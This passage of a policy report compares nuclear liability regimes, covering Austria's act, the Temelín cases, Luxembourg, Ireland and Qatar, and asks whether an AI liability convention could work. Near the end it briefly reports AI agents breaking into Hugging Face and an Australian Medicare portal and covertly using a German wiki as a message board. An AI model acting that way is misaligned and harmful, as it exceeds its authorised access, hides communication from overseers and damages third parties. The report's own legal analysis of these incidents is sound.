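For damage in Austria, the local Austrian court can hear the claim, and the victim can insist on Austrian law. But if Austrian law governs damage in another country, the act limits victims to what their own national law would allow.

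### An Austrian landowner and a Czech reactor

Suppose an accident at Temelín, a Czech plant near the Austrian border, contaminates a farm in Upper Austria. The landowner can sue ČEZ, the plant's operator, in the local court and ask it to apply Austrian law. The landowner does not need to find out what went wrong at the plant. If the contamination has seriously harmed the environment and ČEZ will not clean it up, the landowner can claim the cost of restoring the land, even if that exceeds the land's value, and can ask for the money in advance.

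The landowner then has to collect the judgment from ČEZ. The act requires operators of Austrian installations to carry at least €406 million of insurance for a power plant, but it does not require this of ČEZ. Most of ČEZ's property is in Czechia, so a Czech court would probably have to enforce the judgment.

If Austria had ratified the Paris Convention and the Joint Protocol, the Vienna rules would apply, because Czechia belongs to the 1963 Vienna Convention and the protocol. The landowner could sue only ČEZ, and only in Czechia. Czech law would set the cap, and if the money ran short, the landowner would recover the same share of the loss as Czech victims. But ČEZ's insurance would be available to pay, and the landowner would not need a court in one country to enforce a judgment from another.

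Victims are entitled to more under the act than under the conventions on almost every point, but the smaller payment under the conventions is more certain. Which is better for victims depends on whether ČEZ could pay claims beyond its insurance and whether Czech courts would make it do so.

### What the Temelín judgments allow

Before any accident, the province of Upper Austria, which owns farmland in the region, asked an Austrian court to order ČEZ to keep radiation from Temelín off its land. The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice twice.

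In the first case, C-343/04, the EU court held in 2006 that the land's location in Austria did not give Austrian courts exclusive jurisdiction. INLEX interprets the judgment to mean that even a suit to prevent emissions from a foreign reactor falls outside the EU rule on disputes over land. Austrian courts could still hear the case on another ground, and did.

The second judgment, C-115/08 in 2009, dealt with what Austrian courts could order. Under Austrian property law, neighbours of an officially licensed plant can claim compensation but can't have its emissions stopped. Austrian courts had given this protection from orders to stop emissions only to plants with Austrian licences. The EU court ruled that refusing it to a plant with a valid Czech licence was discrimination by nationality.

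A state without reactors can therefore let its residents claim compensation in its own courts, but it cannot use those courts to stop a properly licensed plant elsewhere in the EU. Neither judgment was about damages after an accident, so nobody has tested how a Czech court would treat a large Austrian award under the 1999 act.

### Protection without joining

The newer conventions give states without reactors less reason to join, because the current Paris text and the 1997 Vienna text already cover damage in non-members that have no nuclear installations. Non-members that have installations may need to offer equivalent benefits to be covered. The older 1963 Vienna text covers damage only in member states and on the high seas, according to WNTI.

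Austria probably does not qualify as a state without nuclear installations, because it operates a research reactor and INLEX points out that the conventions' definitions include research reactors. Austria would therefore have to show that its law offers equivalent benefits and, for the Paris Convention, rests on the same principles. That would be difficult, because its act lets victims sue suppliers and does not send all claims to a single court.

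| State outside | Reactors in | Treaty that applies | Cover without joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | France, Belgium | Paris | Yes |
| Ireland | United Kingdom, France | Paris | Yes |
| Austria | Slovenia, Switzerland | Paris | Doubtful |
| Austria | Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary | 1963 Vienna | No |
| Qatar | United Arab Emirates | 1997 Vienna | Yes |
| Qatar | Iran | None | No |

Luxembourg and Ireland benefit most. The Irish minister complained in 1988 that Ireland could not claim, but this is no longer true for accidents in Britain. Irish victims can now claim in British courts against an operator liable for up to €1.1 billion in 2026, and Ireland took on no obligations in return. Irish victims also keep whatever rights they have to sue at home, because the conventions "cannot oust the jurisdiction of non-convention States", as INLEX puts it.

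The drafters had a good reason to cover victims in states that stayed out, since refusing would punish them for their government's decision. But as a result, an Irish or Luxembourg government that joined would give up the right to have claims heard in its own courts and gain mainly access to the public money in the Brussels system. Austria, which has cited victims' interests in refusing to join, benefits least from this coverage, because its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian neighbours have 15 reactors between them, all on the 1963 terms.

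Ireland's position could change. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, has said the country should look at nuclear energy, according to The Journal's *Taoiseach doubles down on nuclear energy comments amid heated Dáil debate*. If Ireland built a reactor, it would lose its automatic cover under the Paris Convention, and the reactor's suppliers would want protection.

### Luxembourg's law and INLEX's reply

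Luxembourg followed Austria's example in 2020, when its parliament passed a nuclear liability law with 56 of 60 votes (Chronicle.lu, 2020). The law makes operators strictly liable without a cap and gives Luxembourg courts jurisdiction over damage in Luxembourg. Its main target is Cattenom, a French plant a few kilometres across the border. *Luxembourg Passes Law on Nuclear Liability* (2021), a commentary published by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers, cites press reports that some politicians hoped to raise the insurance costs of such plants.

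INLEX argues for membership largely on the grounds that it makes judgments enforceable and shares limited money fairly. The first argument is weaker inside the EU, where member states normally have to enforce one another's judgments. The committee examining the bill relied on this obligation in the Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission de l'Environnement, du Climat, de l'Energie* (2020), quoting a 2004 EU decision that said Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg would go on applying the ordinary EU rules to nuclear damage.

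The quotation leaves out part of the recital. The missing part, which Lexaris reproduces, lets Paris members go on applying the convention. A French court might therefore decide that only French courts had jurisdiction and refuse to enforce a Luxembourg judgment. A Czech court may be less likely to refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment against ČEZ, because the 1963 Vienna text does not cover damage in Austria and so gives the court no competing rule to apply. Both points are inferences, as no court has decided either. EAPIL warns that state immunity could also be an obstacle in Luxembourg if an operator has close links to a foreign state.

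An Irish victim who wins in an Irish court against a British operator can no longer use EU rules to enforce the judgment in the UK, because the UK has left the EU. INLEX's argument about enforcement is therefore strongest for Ireland.

Whether Luxembourg's victims would do better inside also depends on the size of the accident. Suppose one happens at Cattenom, which the French state-owned company EDF runs:

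- If the total damage is below €700 million, Luxembourg's victims can recover in full in France whether or not Luxembourg is a member. Staying out adds the option of suing at home.
- Between €700 million and €1.5 billion, they would be better off if Luxembourg belonged to both the Paris and Brussels conventions, because public money would cover the rest. As outsiders they would have to pursue EDF for it.
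- Above €1.5 billion, members' victims would face a shortfall too. The right to pursue EDF's other assets could then be valuable, if EDF still had any and French courts allowed it.

Fair sharing matters in the last case. Luxembourg's Chamber of Commerce asked what would happen if French proceedings used up the available money before a Luxembourg court ruled. In 2019 it complained that parliament's amendments had not dealt with the risk of an insolvent operator. The race for assets that INLEX describes could therefore hurt the victims the law is meant to help. If EDF could pay everyone, there would be no race, and the argument for a single court would be much weaker.

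### Currie's criticism

The lawyer Duncan Currie, in *The problems and gaps in the nuclear liability conventions*, argues that the system mainly serves the industry. He thinks only two of the five features shared by the Paris and Vienna conventions, strict liability and compulsory insurance, significantly benefit victims. The other three, the liability caps, the channeling of liability to the operator and the single national court, protect operators and suppliers. An operator might go bankrupt without a cap, but "limited liability may lead to the ruin of the victim".

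Currie does not accept the limits of the insurance market as a justification for capping liability. Non-nuclear states can fairly ask why they should bear a risk too large for insurers. Currie also objects that the 1997 Vienna text, despite its wider coverage, still makes foreign victims sue in the courts of the installation state, which would also interpret the definition of damage. Currie would prefer unlimited liability, shared by all the companies responsible, and a neutral tribunal.

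Some of this criticism predates the newer treaties' entry into force, but a study for the Irish government supports the objections to the amounts and the definition of damage. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Nuclear Accident* (Curtis, Morgenroth and Coyne, 2016) estimated that an accident in north-western Europe would cost Ireland between €4 billion and €161 billion. The lowest figure assumes that no radiation reaches Ireland but tourists and food buyers stay away. Currie calls this "rumor damage" and thinks the conventions may well not cover it. With low-level contamination, the estimated loss rises to €18 billion, about 16 times the British cap.

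Currie's proposals would help most after an accident that costs more than the cap but less than the responsible companies could pay. They would help less if the accident bankrupted all of those companies, because an unlimited claim against an insolvent company is worth little. A neutral tribunal would address the objection to foreign courts while keeping INLEX's single court, but reactor states would have to agree to it.

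### Qatar's options

Qatar has no reactors, but the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates is about 275 km away and Iran's Bushehr plant is across the Gulf. Al Maadeed considers four options: joining the Paris or Vienna convention together with the Joint Protocol, joining the CSC, making agreements with neighbours, or relying on general international law.

Al Maadeed advises Qatar against joining the conventions because channeling would protect suppliers that Qatar does not need, and Qatari victims of an accident at Barakah would have to sue in Emirati courts. When Al Maadeed wrote, Qatar was in a diplomatic dispute with several neighbours, including the Emirates. Al Maadeed also objects to contributing to the CSC fund after an accident as far away as Montenegro. But on the fund's 2015 figures, a member with no reactors and 1% of the members' UN assessments would have owed less than $200,000.

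Al Maadeed misses a stronger argument for staying out, which is that Qatari victims can already claim against Barakah's operator, up to a cap of SDR 450 million (about $630 million). The Emirates belong to the 1997 Vienna Convention, which also covers victims in non-member states, although the article describes the conventions as making operators liable only towards member states. Joining the CSC would add access to its fund.

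No convention would help Qatar after an accident at Bushehr, because Iran belongs to none. Al Maadeed prefers an agreement between Qatar and Iran, with general international law as the fallback. That fallback is weak. By the article's own account, the Soviet Union paid its neighbours nothing after Chernobyl, and the International Court of Justice could not hear a case without Soviet consent. An agreement with Iran would therefore give Qatar protection that neither joining a convention nor passing a national law like Austria's could reliably provide.

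## Proposals for an AI liability convention and how AI differs from reactors

Most countries use AI models developed by companies elsewhere, so they are in roughly the same position as Austria or Luxembourg, which are exposed to reactors in neighboring countries. No government seems to have proposed a liability convention for AI. Lawyers and insurers have borrowed the nuclear model mainly for national law. International work so far consists of academic studies and an early project on guidance for legislators.

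### Proposals for national law

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed applying most of the nuclear rules to AI. The developer of an advanced model would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

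Trout argues that liability alone gives a company too little reason to be careful, because it cannot pay more than it owns, and that insurance should therefore be compulsory. The most successful AI companies are also likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite present cost, which even an overconfident company has to consider.

The cap would keep premiums affordable, but Trout would set it well above what a developer could pay on its own. Trout suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion, almost 500 times the CSC minimum, would probably lead companies to develop less without making them more careful.

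In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further, suggesting that the leading AI companies could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The companies could also transfer some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. For the largest losses, they suggest a government backstop like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. They say the government pays under that act once insurers and the industry have paid about $13.5 billion, but this is a generous reading, because Congress decides on any further compensation only after the accident. Trout now works for an AI underwriting company, which would gain from a larger insurance market.

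The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not cap liability or require insurance. Victims would keep every other claim they have under state law, so the bill, unlike the nuclear conventions, does not channel liability to a single party.

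Other proposals adapt or resemble single parts of the nuclear system. One on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, much as American reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* recommends public support similar to that in the Price-Anderson Act. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

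### International proposals

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks how people could be compensated for harm from an AI system developed or run in another country. Tran compares the nuclear conventions with vaccine injury schemes, the International Monetary Fund's role in financial crises, and environmental agreements. Tran thinks strict liability, channeling and pooled funds look useful, but declines to propose an institution because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so high. Tran also cites a November 2025 Financial Times report in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for forcing AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. A national law could impose that requirement without a treaty.

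*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposed guarantee schemes for victims who could not realistically win in court, with the AI industry paying at least part of the cost. It called for countries to coordinate through joint initiatives or compatible national measures.

The closest thing to a negotiation on AI liability is a project at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on harmonising private law. According to UNIDROIT's *Projects to be initiated under the 2026-2028 Work Programme* (2026), its members approved a German proposal on liability for digital risks, including AI, in December 2025. The project has medium priority. Its first stage will help legislators work out what to consider when writing such laws. If its governing council agrees, UNIDROIT would draft principles on liability in a second stage. The principles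 would not oblige any state to pay into a fund or any court to turn away a claim.

### A minimal AI convention

An AI convention would need at least five features to be comparable to the nuclear conventions: a liable developer, a minimum amount of compensation, required insurance, a single court to hear claims, and a shared fund. The table adapts these features from the CSC. "Host state" means the state where the developer is based.

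| Feature | CSC | Minimal AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The operator, without proof of fault | The developer, without proof of fault |
| Minimum sum | SDR 300 million (about $420 million) | At least $1 billion |
| Insurance | The operator's, with the installation state covering any gap | The developer's, with the host state covering any gap |
| Court | Normally where the accident happened | In the host state |
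| Shared fund | Members pay mainly according to reactor capacity | Members pay mainly according to computing capacity |

The convention would also have to define the accidents it covers. Nuclear damage is fairly easy to identify because it comes from radiation or nuclear material, but AI could contribute to almost any kind of harm. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The Future of Life Institute's thresholds are one possible starting point. By those thresholds, the CSC minimum appears too low for AI, because it would cover less than half of the smallest property loss that the bill treats as catastrophic.

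The rule on courts is harder to adapt because a faulty model could cause harm in dozens of states at once. If nobody can establish where a nuclear accident happened, the conventions give jurisdiction to the courts of the installation state. The closest equivalent for AI is a court in the host state.

Companies that only use the model would need protection from claims, or the developer's insurance would have to cover those claims, as under American economic channeling. Otherwise victims could sue those companies in other courts, and the single court would control only part of the money.

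### Harm in many states at once

A reactor stands in one place, and the states nearest to it usually face the most risk from an accident. But companies train an AI model in one state and sell access to it in most others, so most victims of a failure could be abroad.

Suppose a faulty update to an American AI model disrupts hospitals and power companies in the United States and 40 other countries. The damage comes to $5 billion, of which $1 billion is in the United States. If the developer's liability is capped at $1 billion and the court treats all victims equally, each recovers 20% of their losses. Victims abroad receive $800 million, or 80% of the money, compared with 30% under equal treatment in the earlier example of an accident on China's coast.

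This gives the host state's government a reason to stay out, because it would be guaranteeing money that mostly leaves the country. The developer has a reason to want the government to join, because without a treaty it could face claims in 41 countries under different rules, many of them with no cap. It could also face several sets of rules within the United States. In a U.S. state that enacts it, the Future of Life Institute's bill applies if a victim lives there or if anyone there could access the model, so several states could apply their own versions to the same accident.

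Companies' demand for protection helped persuade Japan, India and the United Kingdom to join the CSC, though each government had other reasons. Based on that record, a host state is probably more likely to join if harm is spread across many countries.

The assets that AI developers hold abroad make other states less likely to join an AI liability convention. An Austrian who wins an award at home against ČEZ, the Czech nuclear operator, has to collect it in Czechia. But a large AI developer may have offices, bank accounts and paying customers in the victim's own country, and a local court could seize the money those customers owe it. A state with a large market would give up that power by joining.

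But if a developer's assets were spread across many countries, that would worsen the race that INLEX describes. If courts in a few large markets seized most of the money, victims in smaller countries might get nothing. Smaller states would therefore gain more from a single court and fund, and the court need not be in the host state. Currie wanted a neutral tribunal for nuclear accidents, and one may be easier to justify for AI because no single state is the obvious place of the accident.

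A convention could also override contracts in which AI developers pass liability to the companies that use their models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter liability, says developers routinely use such contracts. A hospital that signed one may have little chance of recovering its losses, even in its own country's courts.

### Few states host developers

Thirty-one states have power reactors, so each can offer 30 others compensation for its own accidents and ask for the same in return. Few states host leading AI developers. If only the United States and China count as hosts, each has one such partner. The other states could promise compensation too, but their developers would rarely cause an accident large enough for the convention to cover. A host state would therefore give much more than it received, which makes it less likely to join.

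A shared fund would also share less of the cost. Suppose every United Nations member joined a $1 billion fund that used the CSC's formula, with computing capacity in place of reactor capacity. The United States pays 22% of the UN's assessments. If it also had 75% of the computing capacity, a figure chosen only for illustration, its contribution after an accident with an American model would be:

$909 million × 0.75 + $91 million × 0.22 = about $702 million

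The other members together would add less than $300 million. If an accident involved another country's model, the CSC's ceiling would limit the American contribution to 30% of the total, or $300 million, and the fund would shrink to about $600 million.

Developers, rather than governments, could pay into the fund. This would meet Luxembourg's objection to paying for accidents it could never cause. Joint liability, as proposed on Oxford Law Blogs, would have a similar effect. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* proposes charging developers for some of the public cost of recovering from cyberattacks that AI made possible. Agreeing on each company's share could be difficult, though, as the United States found when it tried to divide its CSC contribution among nuclear suppliers.

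The lack of reciprocity may matter less than it seems. The United States joined the CSC mainly to protect its suppliers. A host state with the same motive would want other states' courts to turn away claims against its developers, and those states can agree to that even if they have no developers of their own. Having few host states could also make an AI convention easier to bring into force. The CSC took more than 17 years to attract enough reactor capacity, whereas two ratifications might cover most of the leading AI developers.

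Other states might also be able to use insurance as leverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how, in 2012, the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their access to liability insurance. A state with a large market could require foreign developers to carry insurance that met the convention's terms, which would give developers more reason to want a common standard. A small country that tried this alone might lose access to the models.

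### No common national law

Japan and the United Kingdom needed to change little in their laws before joining the CSC, and China and South Korea adopted many of the nuclear rules without joining any convention. AI law has no similar set of shared rules. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement among stakeholders. Fault-based claims therefore generally depend on each member state's tort law, as Baker McKenzie explains. The EU has revised its rules on defective products, but UNIDROIT finds that national approaches around the world are diverging.

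Lawyers also disagree on whether AI needs special liability rules. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, under which a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy as a case study but argues for better safety documentation within existing tort law.

Many governments would therefore have to introduce strict liability, a cap and compulsory insurance all at once, for an industry they may be trying to attract, which makes them less likely to join. A conflict over a single rule, on claims against suppliers, caused India trouble for years.

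A state that has not yet passed an AI liability law has no existing system to protect. The United States needed its exemption under the CSC largely because it already had the Price-Anderson Act. An early AI convention could give legislators a model before national laws diverge further. But states might copy the rules without joining the treaty, as China did with the nuclear conventions.

The chance to start early may not last. If American states passed the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims would gain a new claim against developers and keep all their existing claims against other companies. The federal government would then have to override state law to accept legal channeling, which it refused to do for the Paris and Vienna conventions.

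### Insurance for a new risk

Mandatory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Nuclear insurers have national pools and decades of experience, while AI insurance is new. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liability from their policies, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

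Past losses are a poor guide to future claims because AI changes quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers could also face many claims at once. Three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Reactors of the same design can share a fault, but it rarely causes accidents at all of them at once.

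For now, states are less likely to join an AI liability convention because the host state would have to cover whatever insurers refused to, as some parties to the Paris Convention already do for late injury claims.

By Tran's account, when nuclear insurance was new in 1957, American operators had to buy only $50 million to $65 million of private cover, with a government guarantee above that. The private layer is now $500 million. Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect private insurers to cope, with some strain, with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A convention could follow the nuclear example by starting with a modest insurance requirement and raising it as the market grew. Until then, taxpayers in the host state would carry much of the risk, largely for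 the benefit of victims abroad.

States without AI developers would gain more if insurance also made accidents less likely, but whether it would is disputed. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risks. Trout argues the opposite in a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it. No single company operates all the copies, and the developer cannot recall them.

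Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's responsibility under local law is relatively clear, but the American developer's is not. Under a convention that made only the developer liable, victims would have to sue in the United States and could not sue the company that sold them the chatbot.

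The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a copy or modified version, for five years after the release. The bill applies only to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, so a small company that removed the model's safeguards would not be liable under it. Other laws could still make that company pay, but a convention with strict legal channeling would protect it from victims' claims unless the treaty made an exception.

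A state whose developers release open models is therefore less likely to join, since those developers would be liable for uses they could not see or stop. Nuclear law offers a partial precedent for holding them liable anyway. Tran points out that the nuclear conventions do not excuse an operator after a terrorist attack, so the operator remains responsible for protecting its plant. An AI developer cannot protect copies on other people's computers, but it can test a model beforehand and decide whether to release it. Insurers would also know from the five-year limit when their exposure ended.

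Negotiators could instead exclude open-weight models and cover only models that developers run themselves. More states might join on those terms, but a developer could then escape liability by publishing its weights.

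## Whether the leading AI states would join

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, and their record on nuclear liability conventions is discouraging. The United States joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) only with an exemption that let it keep its own law, and China has joined no nuclear liability convention. But both have joined liability treaties for other technologies, so a general dislike of such treaties cannot explain their nuclear record.

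### Space, aviation and oil

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 has bound the United States since 1973 and China since 1988. If a satellite falls on people or property, the state that launched it is liable without proof of fault and without a cap. On paper this is harsher than any of the nuclear conventions, but governments control every step of a claim. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two sides cannot agree, a commission makes an award, which is only a recommendation unless both agreed to treat it as binding. The convention does not require states to change their tort law or companies to buy insurance.

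Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars after a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978. The Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

The Montreal Convention of 1999, on international air travel, took effect for the United States in 2003 and for China in 2005. It makes an airline strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to SDR 151,880, or about $213,000. Above that amount, liability is unlimited unless the airline proves that it was not negligent. A dead passenger's family can usually sue in the passenger's home country if the airline does business there.

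The Montreal Convention replaces passengers' claims under local law and rules out punitive damages. The United States has therefore let a treaty override state tort law at least once, but it gained a lot in return. It had complained for decades that the liability cap in the older Warsaw Convention was too low for American passengers, and in 1965 it gave notice that it would leave. It withdrew the notice after airlines agreed to pay more. The Montreal Convention removed the cap and gave Americans better access to their own courts. It also left passengers free to sue aircraft manufacturers under ordinary law.

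Neither power joined the 1952 Rome Convention, which covers people on the ground when an aircraft crashes. It caps the aircraft operator's liability and normally sends claims to the courts where the damage happened. The convention is the closer parallel to AI because many victims of a catastrophic AI failure would have no contract with the developer.

The United States also stayed out of the conventions on oil spills from tankers. In 1984 governments agreed to raise the compensation limits, partly to attract it. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed its own Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act lets U.S. states impose higher or unlimited liability on shipowners, which the conventions would have prevented. The 1984 revision never took effect. In 1992 governments adopted much the same terms again, but with conditions for taking effect that they could meet without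 the United States. About 120 countries now belong to the compensation fund set up under those terms.

China joined the main 1992 convention on oil pollution liability, which makes shipowners strictly liable up to a cap and requires them to carry insurance. But it extended the companion treaty on a shared compensation fund only to Hong Kong, and later set up a separate national fund for the mainland.

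| Treaty | Who is liable | Where victims claim | United States bound since | China bound since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention, 1972 | Launching state, no cap | Government to government | 1973 | 1988 |
| Montreal Convention, 1999 | Airline, no overall cap | One of several courts, often at home | 2003 | 2005 |
| Rome Convention, 1952 | Aircraft operator, capped | Where the damage happened | Never | Never |
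| Oil liability convention, 1992 | Shipowner, capped | Where the damage happened | Never | 2000 |
| Oil fund convention, 1992 | Shared fund paid for by oil importers | Where the damage happened | Never | Hong Kong only |
| CSC, 1997 | Nuclear operator, cap allowed | Normally where the accident happened | 2015 | Never |

The United States and China both joined the space and air treaties. Each could expect to be on both sides of a claim, and neither treaty forced a large change in domestic law on which victims may sue whom. The size of the liability does not explain which treaties they joined, since neither of these has an overall cap. The United States stayed out of the oil treaties, which would have required it to restrict its states, and this fits the pattern. The oil record also shows that China will accept strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap by treaty when its own coast stands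 to benefit. China seems less willing to pay into a common fund, though one treaty is thin evidence.

An AI convention like the one in the previous section would do badly on both points. It would change who can sue whom, and the few states that host developers would mostly pay compensation rather than receive it.

### The United States

The United States normally joins a treaty only if the president sends it to the Senate and two thirds of the senators present vote for it. President Donald Trump is unlikely to send the Senate an AI liability treaty. On 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

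The Trump administration does support liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The administration therefore accepts the first principle of a convention, that the developer should pay. But its preference for existing law rules out most of the rest, because that law has no cap, no compulsory insurance and no single court.

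The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows the same preference. AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists controls and audits. Audits may prevent accidents, but the accord seems to give victims no claim to compensation. The government has since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors, so it is willing to press them, at least on prevention.

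It is unclear how far existing law applies to AI agents. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for the actions of a rogue agent or how careful a company has to be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when software acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

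At a Senate hearing covered by Roll Call, Paul Ohm, another law professor, was more optimistic, arguing that state tort law is flexible enough to handle AI. Courts have begun to apply it to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Ohm still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

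Several members of Congress want to do something close to that:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, notes that both developers and operators could face criminal as well as civil liability.
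- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious liability regime.

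The United States has no federal rule on AI liability. The SAFE AI Act would create one that other governments could compare with their own. But its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its only Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, stressed that Utah and other states could keep their own safeguards. The two rival bills on frontier AI also leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress passes any of these bills in this form, victims will keep their state claims, and a later treaty with a liability cap and a single court would have to take those claims away.

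Other drafts would instead override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes another that paired a similar override with strict liability. Campaigners for strict state laws would have good reason to dislike such bills, but the bills would make a treaty easier to join, because Congress would already have settled the kind of federal-state conflict that kept the United States out of the Paris and Vienna conventions.

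None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump could still veto it.

Congress can also protect Americans from foreign models without a treaty. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would bar foreign developers from offering a system in the United States until they named an agent there to receive lawsuits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that did not comply. A plaintiff who won might still have to collect the money abroad, but a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to pay.

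### Would lawsuits make developers want a cap?

The American nuclear industry wanted the CSC because it feared lawsuits. AI developers now face lawsuits too. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

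OpenAI had already supported a limit on liability before the break-in. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have freed a developer from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, if it had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability at almost the same thresholds.

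Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and experts expected the bill to fail. An earlier and narrower Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, offered developers protection from lawsuits if they published information about how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, 2025).

Public positions have since moved away from such shields. A June 2026 policy blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, accepted liability for severe harm with "no blanket safe harbor", though the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it for stating this only as a principle. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that both companies endorsed the Illinois law requiring outside safety audits, which the governor signed in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that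 after the break-in OpenAI asked the state to strengthen a safety law it had once opposed.

This is limited evidence, because a company has an incentive to sound responsible just after its agents have attacked another company, and it may change its position when it faces a judgment for billions of dollars. A company could also accept liability without a blanket exemption and still want a cap, since a cap like the nuclear industry's would leave the developer paying a large sum.

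But even a strong demand for a cap may not lead to demand for a treaty. California is suing a company based in California, and Congress can protect developers from suits like that by statute, as it did for reactor owners in 1957. Other countries' consent is needed only to protect developers from claims in those countries. A cap on compensation also would not normally limit government fines or stop a court from ordering safety measures.

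AI companies have so far faced few of the foreign lawsuits that nuclear suppliers feared. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. These cases show that one company's system can cause harm in several countries, but none has led to such a lawsuit.

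Domestic lawsuits could still help a treaty indirectly by pushing Congress to cap liability, require insurance and set a fixed sum for victims. The United States would then have an AI equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which it could ask other states to recognise in a convention. Without such a law, it has little to offer in exchange for an exemption.

### China

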